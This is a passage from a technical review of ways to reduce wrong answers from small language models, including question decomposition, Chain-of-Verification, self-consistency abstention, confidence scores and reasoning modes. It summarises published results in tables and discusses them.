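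The single-call prompt includes worked examples and the direct prompt does not, which also favours decomposition. The examples show the model what kind of answer the dataset expects as well as how to follow a plan. Wang, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Self-prompted Chain-of-Thought on Large Language Models for Open-domain Multi-hop Reasoning*, give an idea of how much this could matter. They tested three open-weight models of 13 billion parameters closed-book, with a plain prompt and with eight model-written examples that solve similar questions step by step. The figures are exact-match percentages on 1,000 questions from each dataset. ComplexWebQuestions is a set of rephrased machine-generated questions.

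| Model | Prompt | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | ComplexWebQuestions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Plain | 0.9 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| Alpaca | Eight examples | 5.3 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 26.5 | 17.4 |
| Vicuna | Plain | 2.3 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 18.3 | 12.6 |
| Vicuna | Eight examples | 8.5 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 32.2 | 21.5 |
| WizardLM | Plain | 2.0 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 10.9 |
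| WizardLM | Eight examples | 7.3 | 24.0 | 27.2 | 31.3 | 22.5 |

The gains of 8.5 to 11.6 points are about as large as those from a single call with a gold decomposition. They reflect the effects of both the examples and the written steps. Wang and colleagues' results for ChatGPT partly separate the two. Its mean score was 19.0% with a plain prompt, 20.6% when told to reason step by step without examples, and 28.8% with step-by-step examples. Examples consisting of simpler question-and-answer pairs gave 18.1%, slightly worse than no examples.

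Steps and examples each helped little alone, but examples of steps helped a lot. Some of that gain may come from formatting, since a model can score higher on exact match by learning to answer in two words. Madhwal and colleagues' judge accepts more variation in wording, so this bias should be smaller in their experiment.

Their published prompts for separate calls contain no worked examples, yet the average overall gain with separate calls was 8.7 points, compared with 9.8 for a single call. Worked examples therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

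Other features of the design put decomposition at a disadvantage. In the separate-call version, the model isn't told what the sub-questions are for, so it can't correct a misreading. In the single-call version, it must return only short values in a fixed format, and a small model that gets the format wrong may lose a right answer.

The ban on visible reasoning has the opposite effect, and probably a larger one. It makes the direct prompt an unusually weak baseline, because without the ban a model might write out some steps even without a plan. Since the experiment compares written steps with no written steps, much of the gain may come simply from writing out steps.

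Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-NeoX, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters from early 2022, gained nothing from any of the step-by-step prompts they tried. They attribute this to its poor ability to follow instructions. Much smaller models released since then can follow instructions.

### Plans the model writes itself

Someone who runs a small model at home has no gold decompositions, so the model has to write its own plans. We can roughly estimate how many must be valid by assuming that a valid plan works as well as a gold one and an invalid plan always produces a wrong answer. Accuracy is then the gold-plan accuracy multiplied by the share of valid plans. Llama 3.1 8B with separate calls would need at least 61% of its plans to be valid to stay ahead of direct prompting. Mistral 7B would need 71% with a single call and 84% with separate calls. About 86% of Qwen2.5-72B's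 plans were valid, so a small model's share could plausibly fall above or below these thresholds.

Plans that a model writes for itself work at 70 billion parameters. In *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought*, Su, Le and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 70B turn each question into a chain of facts with gaps in it. For a question about the flag of the country where the Bahamas Securities Exchange is based, the first link is "Bahamas Securities Exchange, country, #1", and the second has a gap for where the flag of #1 applies. In the full system, a search engine and a database filled most of the gaps, but in one test the model filled them all from memory.

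| Dataset | Direct prompting, exact match | Own plan, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 33% | 46% |
| MuSiQue | 14% | 24% |
| Bamboogle | about 23% | 42% |

The direct score for Bamboogle is inferred from the improvement Su and colleagues report for their full system. Both prompts included worked examples, so one objection to the newer experiment does not apply here. The gains are similar to those of Llama 3.3 70B with gold plans, which were 9.6 points on MuSiQue and 26.8 on Bamboogle with a single call. Decomposition had one advantage here, because the model drafted several plans for each question, discarded the malformed ones and took the most common result. Su and colleagues tested the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters only with outside sources of facts.

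The evidence for small models is less encouraging. When small models wrote their own plans in Wu and colleagues' tests on Bamboogle, Mistral 7B got two fewer questions right than with direct prompting, and Vicuna-13B got five fewer. Vicuna's plans were often poor. For "When was the longest bridge in the world opened?", its first step was to define a bridge, while GPT-3.5's was to identify the longest one. Even with GPT-3.5's plans, neither small model scored higher than it had with direct prompting.

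Both experiments used the same version of Mistral 7B on practically the same questions, but decomposition raised the score by about 20 points in one and lowered it slightly in the other. The scores with decomposition were similar, at 36% to 37% with gold plans and 38.4% with the model's own plans. Almost all of the difference comes from direct prompting, which scored 15.6% in one experiment and 40.0% in the other.

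The most likely cause is the wording of the direct prompt. Madhwal and colleagues required a one-line answer without reasoning. If Wu and colleagues let Mistral reply more freely, it may often have stated the linking fact before answering, which would have given it most of the benefit of a plan. But in the same direct setting, GPT-3.5 solved only 20.3% of school mathematics problems, compared with 65.1% when it planned first, so it can't usually have been writing out its working there. The two teams also marked answers differently, which could account for part of the gap.

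A small model's own plans can be useful on mathematics problems, where Vicuna's accuracy rose from 9.4% to 28.5% when it planned for itself. These problems state all the facts in the question, so the model only has to work through them. On Bamboogle it must also recall the facts, and neither small model has yet gained from a plan it wrote itself.

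## Using sub-questions to catch wrong answers

Sub-questions can also test an answer the model has already given. This is easier for a small model than producing the answer, because a check can be useful even if it shows only that the answer is doubtful. The program can then have the model revise the answer or replace it with "I don't know".

### Chain-of-Verification

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had one model do all the checking itself, without a search engine. They illustrate the method with a request for politicians born in New York City.

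1. Draft. The model answers as usual, and its list includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. Plan the checks. The model reads the request and the draft, then writes questions that test the draft's claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. Answer the checks. The model answers these questions without seeing the draft. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump, and Boston for Bloomberg.
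4. Revise. The model sees the draft again, together with the checks and their answers, and writes a new list without Clinton or Bloomberg.

Hiding the draft in step 3 matters because a model tends to repeat its earlier claims when they are in its context. Dhuliawala and colleagues tried a joint version that keeps the draft in the context, a two-step version that answers all the checks together without the draft, and a factored version that gives each check its own prompt, as in separate-call decomposition. They also tried prompting the model after each check to judge whether the answer is consistent with the draft.

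That comparison can cast doubt on a true statement when the check is about a neighbouring fact, as one of their own examples shows. The draft statement is that the Mexican-American War followed the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The check question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. Dhuliawala and colleagues say the model should detect an inconsistency, but both dates are right, because Texas broke away in 1836 and joined the United States nine years later.

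They tested the method on Llama 65B, an open-weight model that Meta released in early 2023. It is much larger than the small models considered here and is now mainly of historical interest. For each task, the table compares the model's ordinary answers with its answers under the version of the method that scored best.

| Task | Measure | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of a given profession born in a given city (56 lists) | Precision | 0.17 | 0.36 |
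| | Wrong entries per list | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| | Right entries per list | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films (55 lists) | Precision | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| MultiSpanQA, closed-book questions with several answers (418 questions) | F1 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 55.9 | 71.4 |
| | Facts per biography | 16.6 | 12.3 |

On the lists of people, the checks removed 77% of the wrong entries but also 36% of the correct ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the loss of correct entries as relatively small, which understates it. Nearly two thirds of the remaining entries were wrong.

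The biographies lost much less correct content. Multiplying the two biography measures gives roughly 9.3 supported statements per biography before checking and 8.8 after. Unsupported statements fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. On MultiSpanQA, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46, so the checks must also have led the model to some right answers that its draft had missed.

A model can catch its own mistakes without new information when the check questions are easier for it than the original task. Only about 17% of the people in Llama 65B's draft lists belonged there, but the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. To write the list, it had to go from a city to the people born there, whereas each check question named a person and asked for the city. The model apparently had information about many birthplaces that it failed to use when it wrote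 the list.

The wording of the checks also matters. On the Wikipedia categories, the factored version reached a precision of 0.22 when the model wrote open questions, 0.19 when it wrote yes/no questions, and 0.16 when the yes/no questions came from a fixed template. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes/no question whether or not the claim was true. "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is therefore a better check than "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?"

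Asking for more reasoning did not have the same effect. When Dhuliawala and colleagues told Llama 2 70B Chat to think step by step, its precision on the lists of people fell from 0.12 to 0.08. Correct entries per list rose from 0.55 to 0.75, but wrong entries rose from 3.93 to 8.92. The model also did slightly worse on the other three tasks.

Lists and biographies suit this method better than one-word trivia answers because they contain many claims that the model can check one at a time. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concludes that prompting a model to correct itself works in tasks with unusually favourable properties, such as having answers that can be split into parts.

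### A check on an 8-billion-parameter model

Barkley and van der Merwe (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Prompting and External Tools in Hallucination Rates*, tested a simplified version on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They used Llama 3 8B, a small model, compressed to fit on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and gave it no documents.

In this simplified version, the model drafts an answer, writes one check question and answers that question separately. In a fourth call, the model judges whether the two answers contradict each other. If they do, it declines to answer. Otherwise, it writes the final answer in a fifth call. In the full method, the model uses several check questions and revises the draft instead of declining to answer.

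They compared this with a method that also takes five calls but needs no check question. The model answers the original question five times, and the program abstains if any answers contradict each other. The table shows right and wrong answers per 1,000 questions, averaged over three runs. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is.

| Temperature | Direct prompting: right / wrong | One check question: right / wrong | Five answers: right / wrong |
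|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 617 / 383 | 484 / 214 | 574 / 246 |
| 0.5 | 604 / 396 | 466 / 212 | 511 / 139 |
| 0.8 | 600 / 400 | 459 / 206 | 471 / 100 |

At a temperature of 0.2, the check question removed 169 wrong answers but also 133 right ones. Using it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about 0.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. Repeating the question at the same temperature left 32 more wrong answers than the check question did, but also 90 more right ones.

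At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.8, repeating the question gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the check question. With each method at its best temperature, asking the question five times at 0.5 still gave 27 more right answers and 75 fewer wrong ones than the check question at 0.2. Barkley and van der Merwe ran no statistical tests because they had only three runs. But at 0.5, the gap of 73 wrong answers between the two methods is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 45 right answers is less certain.

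For short factual questions, then, a small model's check question adds little beyond what repetition provides, and it loses more right answers. The check adds three steps where the model can make a mistake, because it has to write a useful question, answer it correctly and judge whether the answers conflict. Barkley and van der Merwe did not measure which of these steps failed most often. Their result also doesn't show that the full method fails on lists or biographies, where each check can be easier than the original request.

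The check was different on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The model chose an option, answered again without seeing the options, and abstained if the two answers didn't match. At a temperature of 0.2, this gave 494 right answers and 153 wrong ones out of about 1,000 questions. The repeated-answer method made at least 184 errors at every temperature, but at that setting it gave 582 right answers.

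Asking the model to criticise and revise its answer did worse than leaving the answer alone. At 0.8, direct prompting produced 664 right answers and 333 wrong ones on MMLU, while one round of criticism and revision produced 605 and 383. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in mathematical reasoning. Over repeated rounds, models flagged more of their wrong answers but also more of their right ones, and the revisions broke more answers than they fixed. Abstaining avoids part of this damage, because a right answer flagged by mistake is then lost but not replaced with a wrong one.

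### Asking the model whether it is right

A program can ask the model directly whether its answer is true, instead of asking a check question. With an open-weight model, the program can also read the probability the model gives to "true" and use it as a confidence score.

How well this works depends heavily on the model and the questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested five open-weight models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The baseline was the probability the model gave its chosen option, averaged over the option's tokens, which requires no extra model call. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard reasoning questions, asking Qwen2.5 7B about its answer raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.89. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.67.

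Some models got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, AUROC for the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama fell from 0.56 to 0.36, so its confidence scores tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 0.61 to 0.49. Summing the token probabilities without averaging them often separated right and wrong answers better than the self-check did.

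Larger models are not reliably better at recognizing their own wrong answers. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compares nine ways of scoring confidence across five models. On medical entrance questions, Ministral 3 3B got about 20% right and GPT-4.1 about 45%, but the best AUROC was 0.74 for the small model and 0.67 for GPT-4.1. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 scored higher, 0.71 to 0.62. These scores are moderate, so a small model's confidence carries some information about its errors, but not enough to separate wrong answers cleanly from right ones.

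### Training the check into the model

A model can also learn to draft, check and compare in a single output. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) built training examples from each model's own answers to TriviaQA questions. In each example, the model answers a question, answers a related check question separately, then answers the original question again with the check in its context. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the check questions and judged whether the first and last answers agreed.

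These examples contain false answers, which the model might learn as facts. To prevent this, Altinisik and colleagues left the false parts out of the training objective, so the model received them as input but was not trained to reproduce them.

The table shows the percentages of TriviaQA questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, in that order. Refusal training teaches a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. With repeated sampling, a model declines a question when several of its answers disagree.

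| Model | Untrained | Refusal training | Repeated sampling | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.5 / 40.8 / 0.7 | 46.6 / 13.2 / 40.3 | 50.0 / 16.4 / 33.5 | 55.5 / 19.6 / 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 / 32.2 / 0.8 | 52.9 / 7.9 / 39.1 | 54.9 / 6.9 / 38.1 | 61.1 / 10.5 / 28.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 / 14.8 / 5.3 | 70.2 / 9.5 / 20.3 | 58.4 / 2.1 / 39.5 | 75.8 / 9.7 / 14.5 |

Checking answers with sub-questions cut Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers by two thirds but also removed six right answers per hundred questions. Refusal training removed slightly more wrong answers, but it also removed 14 right ones per hundred questions. Repeated sampling left the fewest wrong answers in both Qwen and Llama, but it made both models decline to answer far more often.

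Rephrasing the question was the most effective single type of check, so much of the benefit may come from asking again in different words. The checks' advantage over sampling nearly disappeared on multi-hop questions. On HotpotQA, which was not part of the training, both methods raised Gemma 2 9B's precision from 44% to 56% and kept about 80% of the model's correct answers.

The effect of training on these examples depended on which model made the mistakes in them. Gemma 2 2B declined only about 4% of TriviaQA questions after training on examples from a Qwen model. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that each model family represents uncertainty differently.

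### Comparing the direct and decomposed answers

Madhwal and colleagues use decomposition to check answers, in a method they call disagreement-based abstention. A program asks a model the question directly, then again with a gold decomposition. A judge model decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. If they do, the program returns the direct answer; otherwise, it replies "I don't know".

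The idea is that a model that knows the facts tends to give the same answer whether it is asked directly or in steps, while its guesses vary. In the Morpurgo example, the model that answers 1943 in steps might guess 1968 when asked directly. Both years are wrong, and the disagreement is a sign that the model is guessing.

The next table gives results for the single-call version. It also shows the F1 for rejecting every answer, calculated from each model's direct accuracy. As before, F1 and AUROC measure how well a method detects wrong direct answers.

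| Dataset | Qwen3-8B: F1, rejecting everything | Qwen3-8B: F1, method | Qwen3-8B: AUROC | Llama 3.3 70B: F1, rejecting everything | Llama 3.3 70B: F1, method | Llama 3.3 70B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Mintaka | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| FRAMES | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
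| CRAG | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| MuSiQue | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

For Qwen3-8B, the F1 scores provide almost no evidence that the method works. Only 12.2% of the model's direct answers on Bamboogle are right, so rejecting every answer matches the method's F1 score, and the pattern is much the same on the other datasets. Llama 3.3 70B is right more often, and the method's F1 scores for it on Bamboogle, Mintaka and HotpotQA are well above those for rejecting every answer.

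AUROC is better evidence. On Bamboogle, Qwen scores 0.82 with this method, well above chance and above the 0.66 from asking "Are you sure?" But half of the AUROC score depends on how many right answers the method keeps, and Qwen had only 15 right direct answers on this dataset, so keeping one more or one fewer would change AUROC by about 0.03. On MuSiQue, the method scores 0.65, barely better than the 0.64 from "Are you sure?"

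Repeated sampling is the better comparison. Madhwal and colleagues had models answer each question seven times and abstain unless nearly all the answers agreed. Averaged over Bamboogle, FRAMES and MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B's AUROC was 0.72 with this method and 0.74 with disagreement between prompts. The gap was much larger for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.65 and 0.81. The evidence that decomposition finds errors that repeated sampling misses is therefore strong for Llama 3.3 70B but weak for Qwen3-8B.

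Both methods use many more tokens than direct prompting. Averaged over all models and datasets, direct prompting used 833 tokens per question, the single-call version used 4,702 (5.6 times as many) and repeated sampling used 5,420 (6.5 times). "Are you sure?" used only 1.3 times as many as direct prompting. Most of the extra tokens are input. The single-call version generates only about 2.5 times as many tokens as direct prompting, so the slowdown on a home computer may be less than 5.6 times.

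Someone who runs a small model for privacy would also have to do without the gold decompositions and the closed judge model. The small model would have to write its own plans and compare its own answers, and nobody has yet reported how well the method works that way. A faulty plan would often produce a different answer, causing the program to reject a right one. Repeated sampling needs no plan, but something still has to compare the answers.

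### What the disagreements contain

Madhwal and colleagues don't report how many right and wrong answers remain after abstention. Their accuracy figures and agreement rates allow an estimate, because two matching answers are nearly always both right or both wrong. These are the approximate counts for the 1,433 questions, again with a single call.

| Model | Direct answer: right / wrong | Decomposed answer: right / wrong | With abstention: right / wrong / abstained |
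|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 247 / 1,186 | 373 / 1,060 | 150 / 144 / 1,139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 291 / 1,142 | 439 / 994 | 196 / 130 / 1,107 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 568 / 865 | 713 / 720 | 434 / 147 / 852 |

The method reduces wrong answers to about 10% of all questions for each model. But the two small models then decline to answer almost four in five questions, and only 51% of Qwen's remaining answers are right. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, Qwen with this method scores barely more than a system that never answers.

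The method also discards much of what decomposition gained. Qwen gets 373 questions right with a decomposition, but the program returns only 150 of those answers and withholds the other 223 because the direct answer disagreed with them. It also withholds 916 wrong answers. The method is therefore worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good.

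Both answers were wrong in about 67% of the disagreements for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though GPT-5.1's share ranged from 43% on Bamboogle to 79% on CRAG. Madhwal and colleagues did not publish these shares for open-weight models, but they can be estimated from the counts above.

| Model | Only the decomposed answer right | Only the direct answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 8% | 72% |
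| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 9% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 16% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 18% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 17% | 67% |

When a small model's direct and decomposed answers differ, the decomposed answer is more than twice as likely to be right, but usually both are wrong. Abstaining therefore removes many more wrong answers than decomposition alone, since choosing either answer would leave most of these errors in place. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a disagreement gives almost no indication of which answer to prefer.

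### Wrong answers that don't change

Methods that look for disagreement can't catch a mistake the model repeats. If a model firmly associates *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* with Michael Morpurgo, it may answer 1943 both directly and in steps, and the program will pass the answer on. By the estimate above, Llama 3.1 8B repeated about 130 of its wrong answers this way.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* by sampling 15 answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer. They tested several detectors separately on these errors and on errors where the samples varied in meaning.

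One detector, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how much they differ. On TriviaQA, it detected Llama 3.1 8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.92 when they varied across samples, but only 0.52 when they were self-consistent. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 0.91 and 0.45. The low scores are partly due to how self-consistent errors are defined, because the answers vary no more than they would for a fact the model firmly knows.

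Asking the model whether its answer was true worked less well on varying errors but better on self-consistent ones, where its AUROC was 0.68 for Llama and 0.75 for Qwen. This suggests combining the two approaches. Madhwal and colleagues tried this with a system that abstained if the answers differed or the model said it wasn't sure. On CRAG, this raised GPT-5.1's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.81 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.73 to 0.67, because the small model had few right answers and the additional abstentions discarded too many of them.

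The number of errors that count as stable depends on how the program varies the question. In Barkley and van der Merwe's test, taking five samples at a temperature of 0.2 left about 64% as many wrong answers as direct prompting, while taking them at 0.8 left only 25% as many. The number also depends on the type of question, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, while two wrong guesses at a birth year seldom do. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right on datasets with many yes/no questions or choices between two names.

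Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They found that varying errors were much rarer in larger models, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Small models therefore make more mistakes overall, but a larger share of those mistakes should show up as disagreement.

A second model can help because models often differ in which mistakes they repeat. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a second model's internal signals as it read the first model's answer. With Qwen2.5 14B as the second model, adding this classifier to one trained on Llama 3.1 8B's own signals raised AUROC for detecting Llama's self-consistent errors on TriviaQA from 0.79 to 0.85. In another test, even a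 3-billion-parameter Llama slightly improved detection of Qwen2.5 7B's errors, from 0.83 to 0.85.

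## Free-form step-by-step reasoning and reasoning models

A decomposition prompt gives the model a list of sub-questions to answer. In a chain of thought, the model writes its own steps before answering, all in one context, and can change course partway. Most models write a chain of thought when given an instruction such as "think step by step". Reasoning models do this without the instruction because their developers trained them to write out long reasoning before answering. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, usually in mathematics or programming, and receives a reward for attempts that end in the right answer.

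The trace often contains a decomposition that the user did not request. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a question about who would have been Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a limit of 512 reasoning tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved her birth to 1958, calculated that she would have turned ten in 1968, went through the prime ministers of the 1960s and answered Harold Wilson. With a limit of 256, it worked out only the new birth year and answered Harold Macmillan, who had left office in 1963.

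### Switching reasoning on

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so the two modes can be compared within one model. Zhao and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models closed-book questions from SimpleQA and FRAMES and told them to answer only if sure and otherwise say "I don't know". The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Model | Test | Reasoning off: right / wrong / declined | Reasoning on: right / wrong / declined |
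|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA | 3.8 / 77.1 / 19.1 | 3.3 / 30.0 / 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | FRAMES | 8.3 / 64.3 / 27.4 | 17.0 / 37.4 / 45.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | SimpleQA | 4.0 / 48.6 / 47.4 | 3.4 / 33.1 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | FRAMES | 8.6 / 37.0 / 54.4 | 18.3 / 34.1 / 47.6 |

The Qwen3-8B results are good evidence that free-form reasoning can make a small model fabricate less. On SimpleQA, which mostly asks for single obscure facts, reasoning didn't help the model recall more of them, but its wrong answers fell by 47 points because it declined far more often. On FRAMES, where the model has to combine facts, right answers doubled and wrong answers fell by 27 points. About a third of that fall corresponds to extra right answers and the rest to extra abstentions. Even so, more than two thirds of the answers it did give were wrong.

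The fall depends on the instruction to decline. When Zhao and colleagues left it out, Qwen3-8B got more than 90% of SimpleQA questions wrong, and longer reasoning brought no consistent improvement. Reasoning also does not make every model more cautious. The closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash declined half as many SimpleQA questions with reasoning on as with it off. Its right answers rose from 12.6% to 22.4%, and its wrong answers from 29.1% to 48.1%.

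Qwen3-8B's accuracy on FRAMES also roughly doubled when Madhwal and colleagues gave it gold decompositions. They required an answer to every question, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the similarity suggests that a small reasoning model can get much of the benefit of a plan without being given one.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning can help even when a question needs only one fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts a model has stored from facts it has not. In large closed models built for reasoning, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the model could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts it had not stored. Qwen3-8B's flat accuracy on SimpleQA is what we would expect if this small model never stored most of the answers.

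Training on mathematics may leave some of this recall unused. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. By default, the models did not reason as well as they could about what they remembered. Telling them to think step by step helped, although they do not need this instruction for mathematics.

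For models without reasoning training, most of the evidence for chain-of-thought prompts concerns accuracy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, worked examples of step-by-step answers roughly doubled the closed-book scores of three open-weight models with 13 billion parameters. Results were worse for longer outputs. When Dhuliawala and colleagues told Llama 2 70B Chat to think step by step, the number of wrong names in its lists more than doubled.

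### Reasoning for longer

Zhao and colleagues tested longer reasoning on 14 reasoning models, six of them open-weight: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and three smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, all 824 from FRAMES and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which covers facts that many people look up.

Some models have an effort setting or a token budget. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, the researchers added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning, up to 12 times. The table shows the main changes, in percentage points of all questions.

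| Model | Increase in reasoning | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low to high effort | Up 3 to 5 on FRAMES by medium effort, then flat | Up 25 on SimpleQA |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | About 530 to 1,580 tokens on SimpleQA | No consistent change | Down 12 on SimpleQA, about 8 on the other two |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Up to 12 extensions | No consistent change | No consistent change |
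| GPT-5 | Low to high effort | Up 3 to 5 on FRAMES by medium effort, then flat | Up 9 on SimpleQA |
| GPT-5 mini | About 300 to 3,300 tokens on SimpleQA | No consistent change | Up 15 on SimpleQA |
| Grok-3 mini | Low to high effort | No consistent change | Down 4.4 on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS, 1.7 on FRAMES |

The first few hundred tokens of reasoning therefore seem to bring most of the benefit. Liu and colleagues similarly found that extra thinking seldom helped consistently across their grid worlds, chess positions and terminal sessions, though these tasks don't test factual recall.

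Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model got wrong at one level of reasoning but not at another. The errors that models avoided mostly became abstentions rather than the correct answers that better recall would produce. On SimpleQA, this was true of 93.1% of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided at high effort and 88.8% of those that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B avoided. Changes in abstention also explained the increases in errors, as 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined at low effort.

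Longer reasoning thus mainly changed how willing a model was to answer, making some models more willing and others less. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on FRAMES. When its reasoning budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the errors it eliminated became correct answers, probably because the smaller budget had cut its reasoning short, as in the question about Princess Diana.

The same pattern held for repeated sampling. When the researchers took the most common of 15 replies instead of a single reply, every model they tested fabricated less. But on SimpleQA, 96.7% of the errors that Qwen3-8B avoided this way became abstentions.

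Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what extra computation can do. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and let I be the information that the trained model holds about the right one. Then

$$\Pr[\text{not right}] \;\geq\; 1-\frac{I+\log 2}{\log m}$$

where "not right" includes abstentions. For a birthday the model knows nothing about, I is 0 and m is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. (Blind guessing fails 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose.) The proof covers any procedure that only sends prompts to a fixed model and processes its replies. That includes a decomposition the model writes for itself and the check questions in Chain-of-Verification. It says nothing about how many of the failures are abstentions, so such methods can still reduce fabrication by declining more often.

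Search removes the limit by adding outside information. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, more reasoning with a search tool raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

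### Questions about things that do not exist

PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen's benchmark of invented names and terms, tests only whether a model declines to answer. They built its more than 60,000 entries, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real names and terms, and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of over two trillion tokens. The table gives the percentage of questions about 1,200 invented events, places and works that each model answered as if the subject were real.

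| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 13.6 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.5 | 24.3 | 20.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.0 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
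| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.2 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 3.9 | 57.7 | 38.0 | 67.5 |

Qwen 3 models improved steadily as size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version invented places and dates at least as often as the smallest one. Llama 3 70B did worse than Llama 3 8B on every type of question.

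Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models fabricate more. The two in the table do have high fabrication rates, but they come from different families than most of the others, and the worst model, Gemma 3 12B, is not a reasoning model. Qwen 3 models reason before answering unless the user turns this off, and Jung and Gonen don't say which setting they used. If reasoning was on, some of the best results in the table belong to reasoning models.

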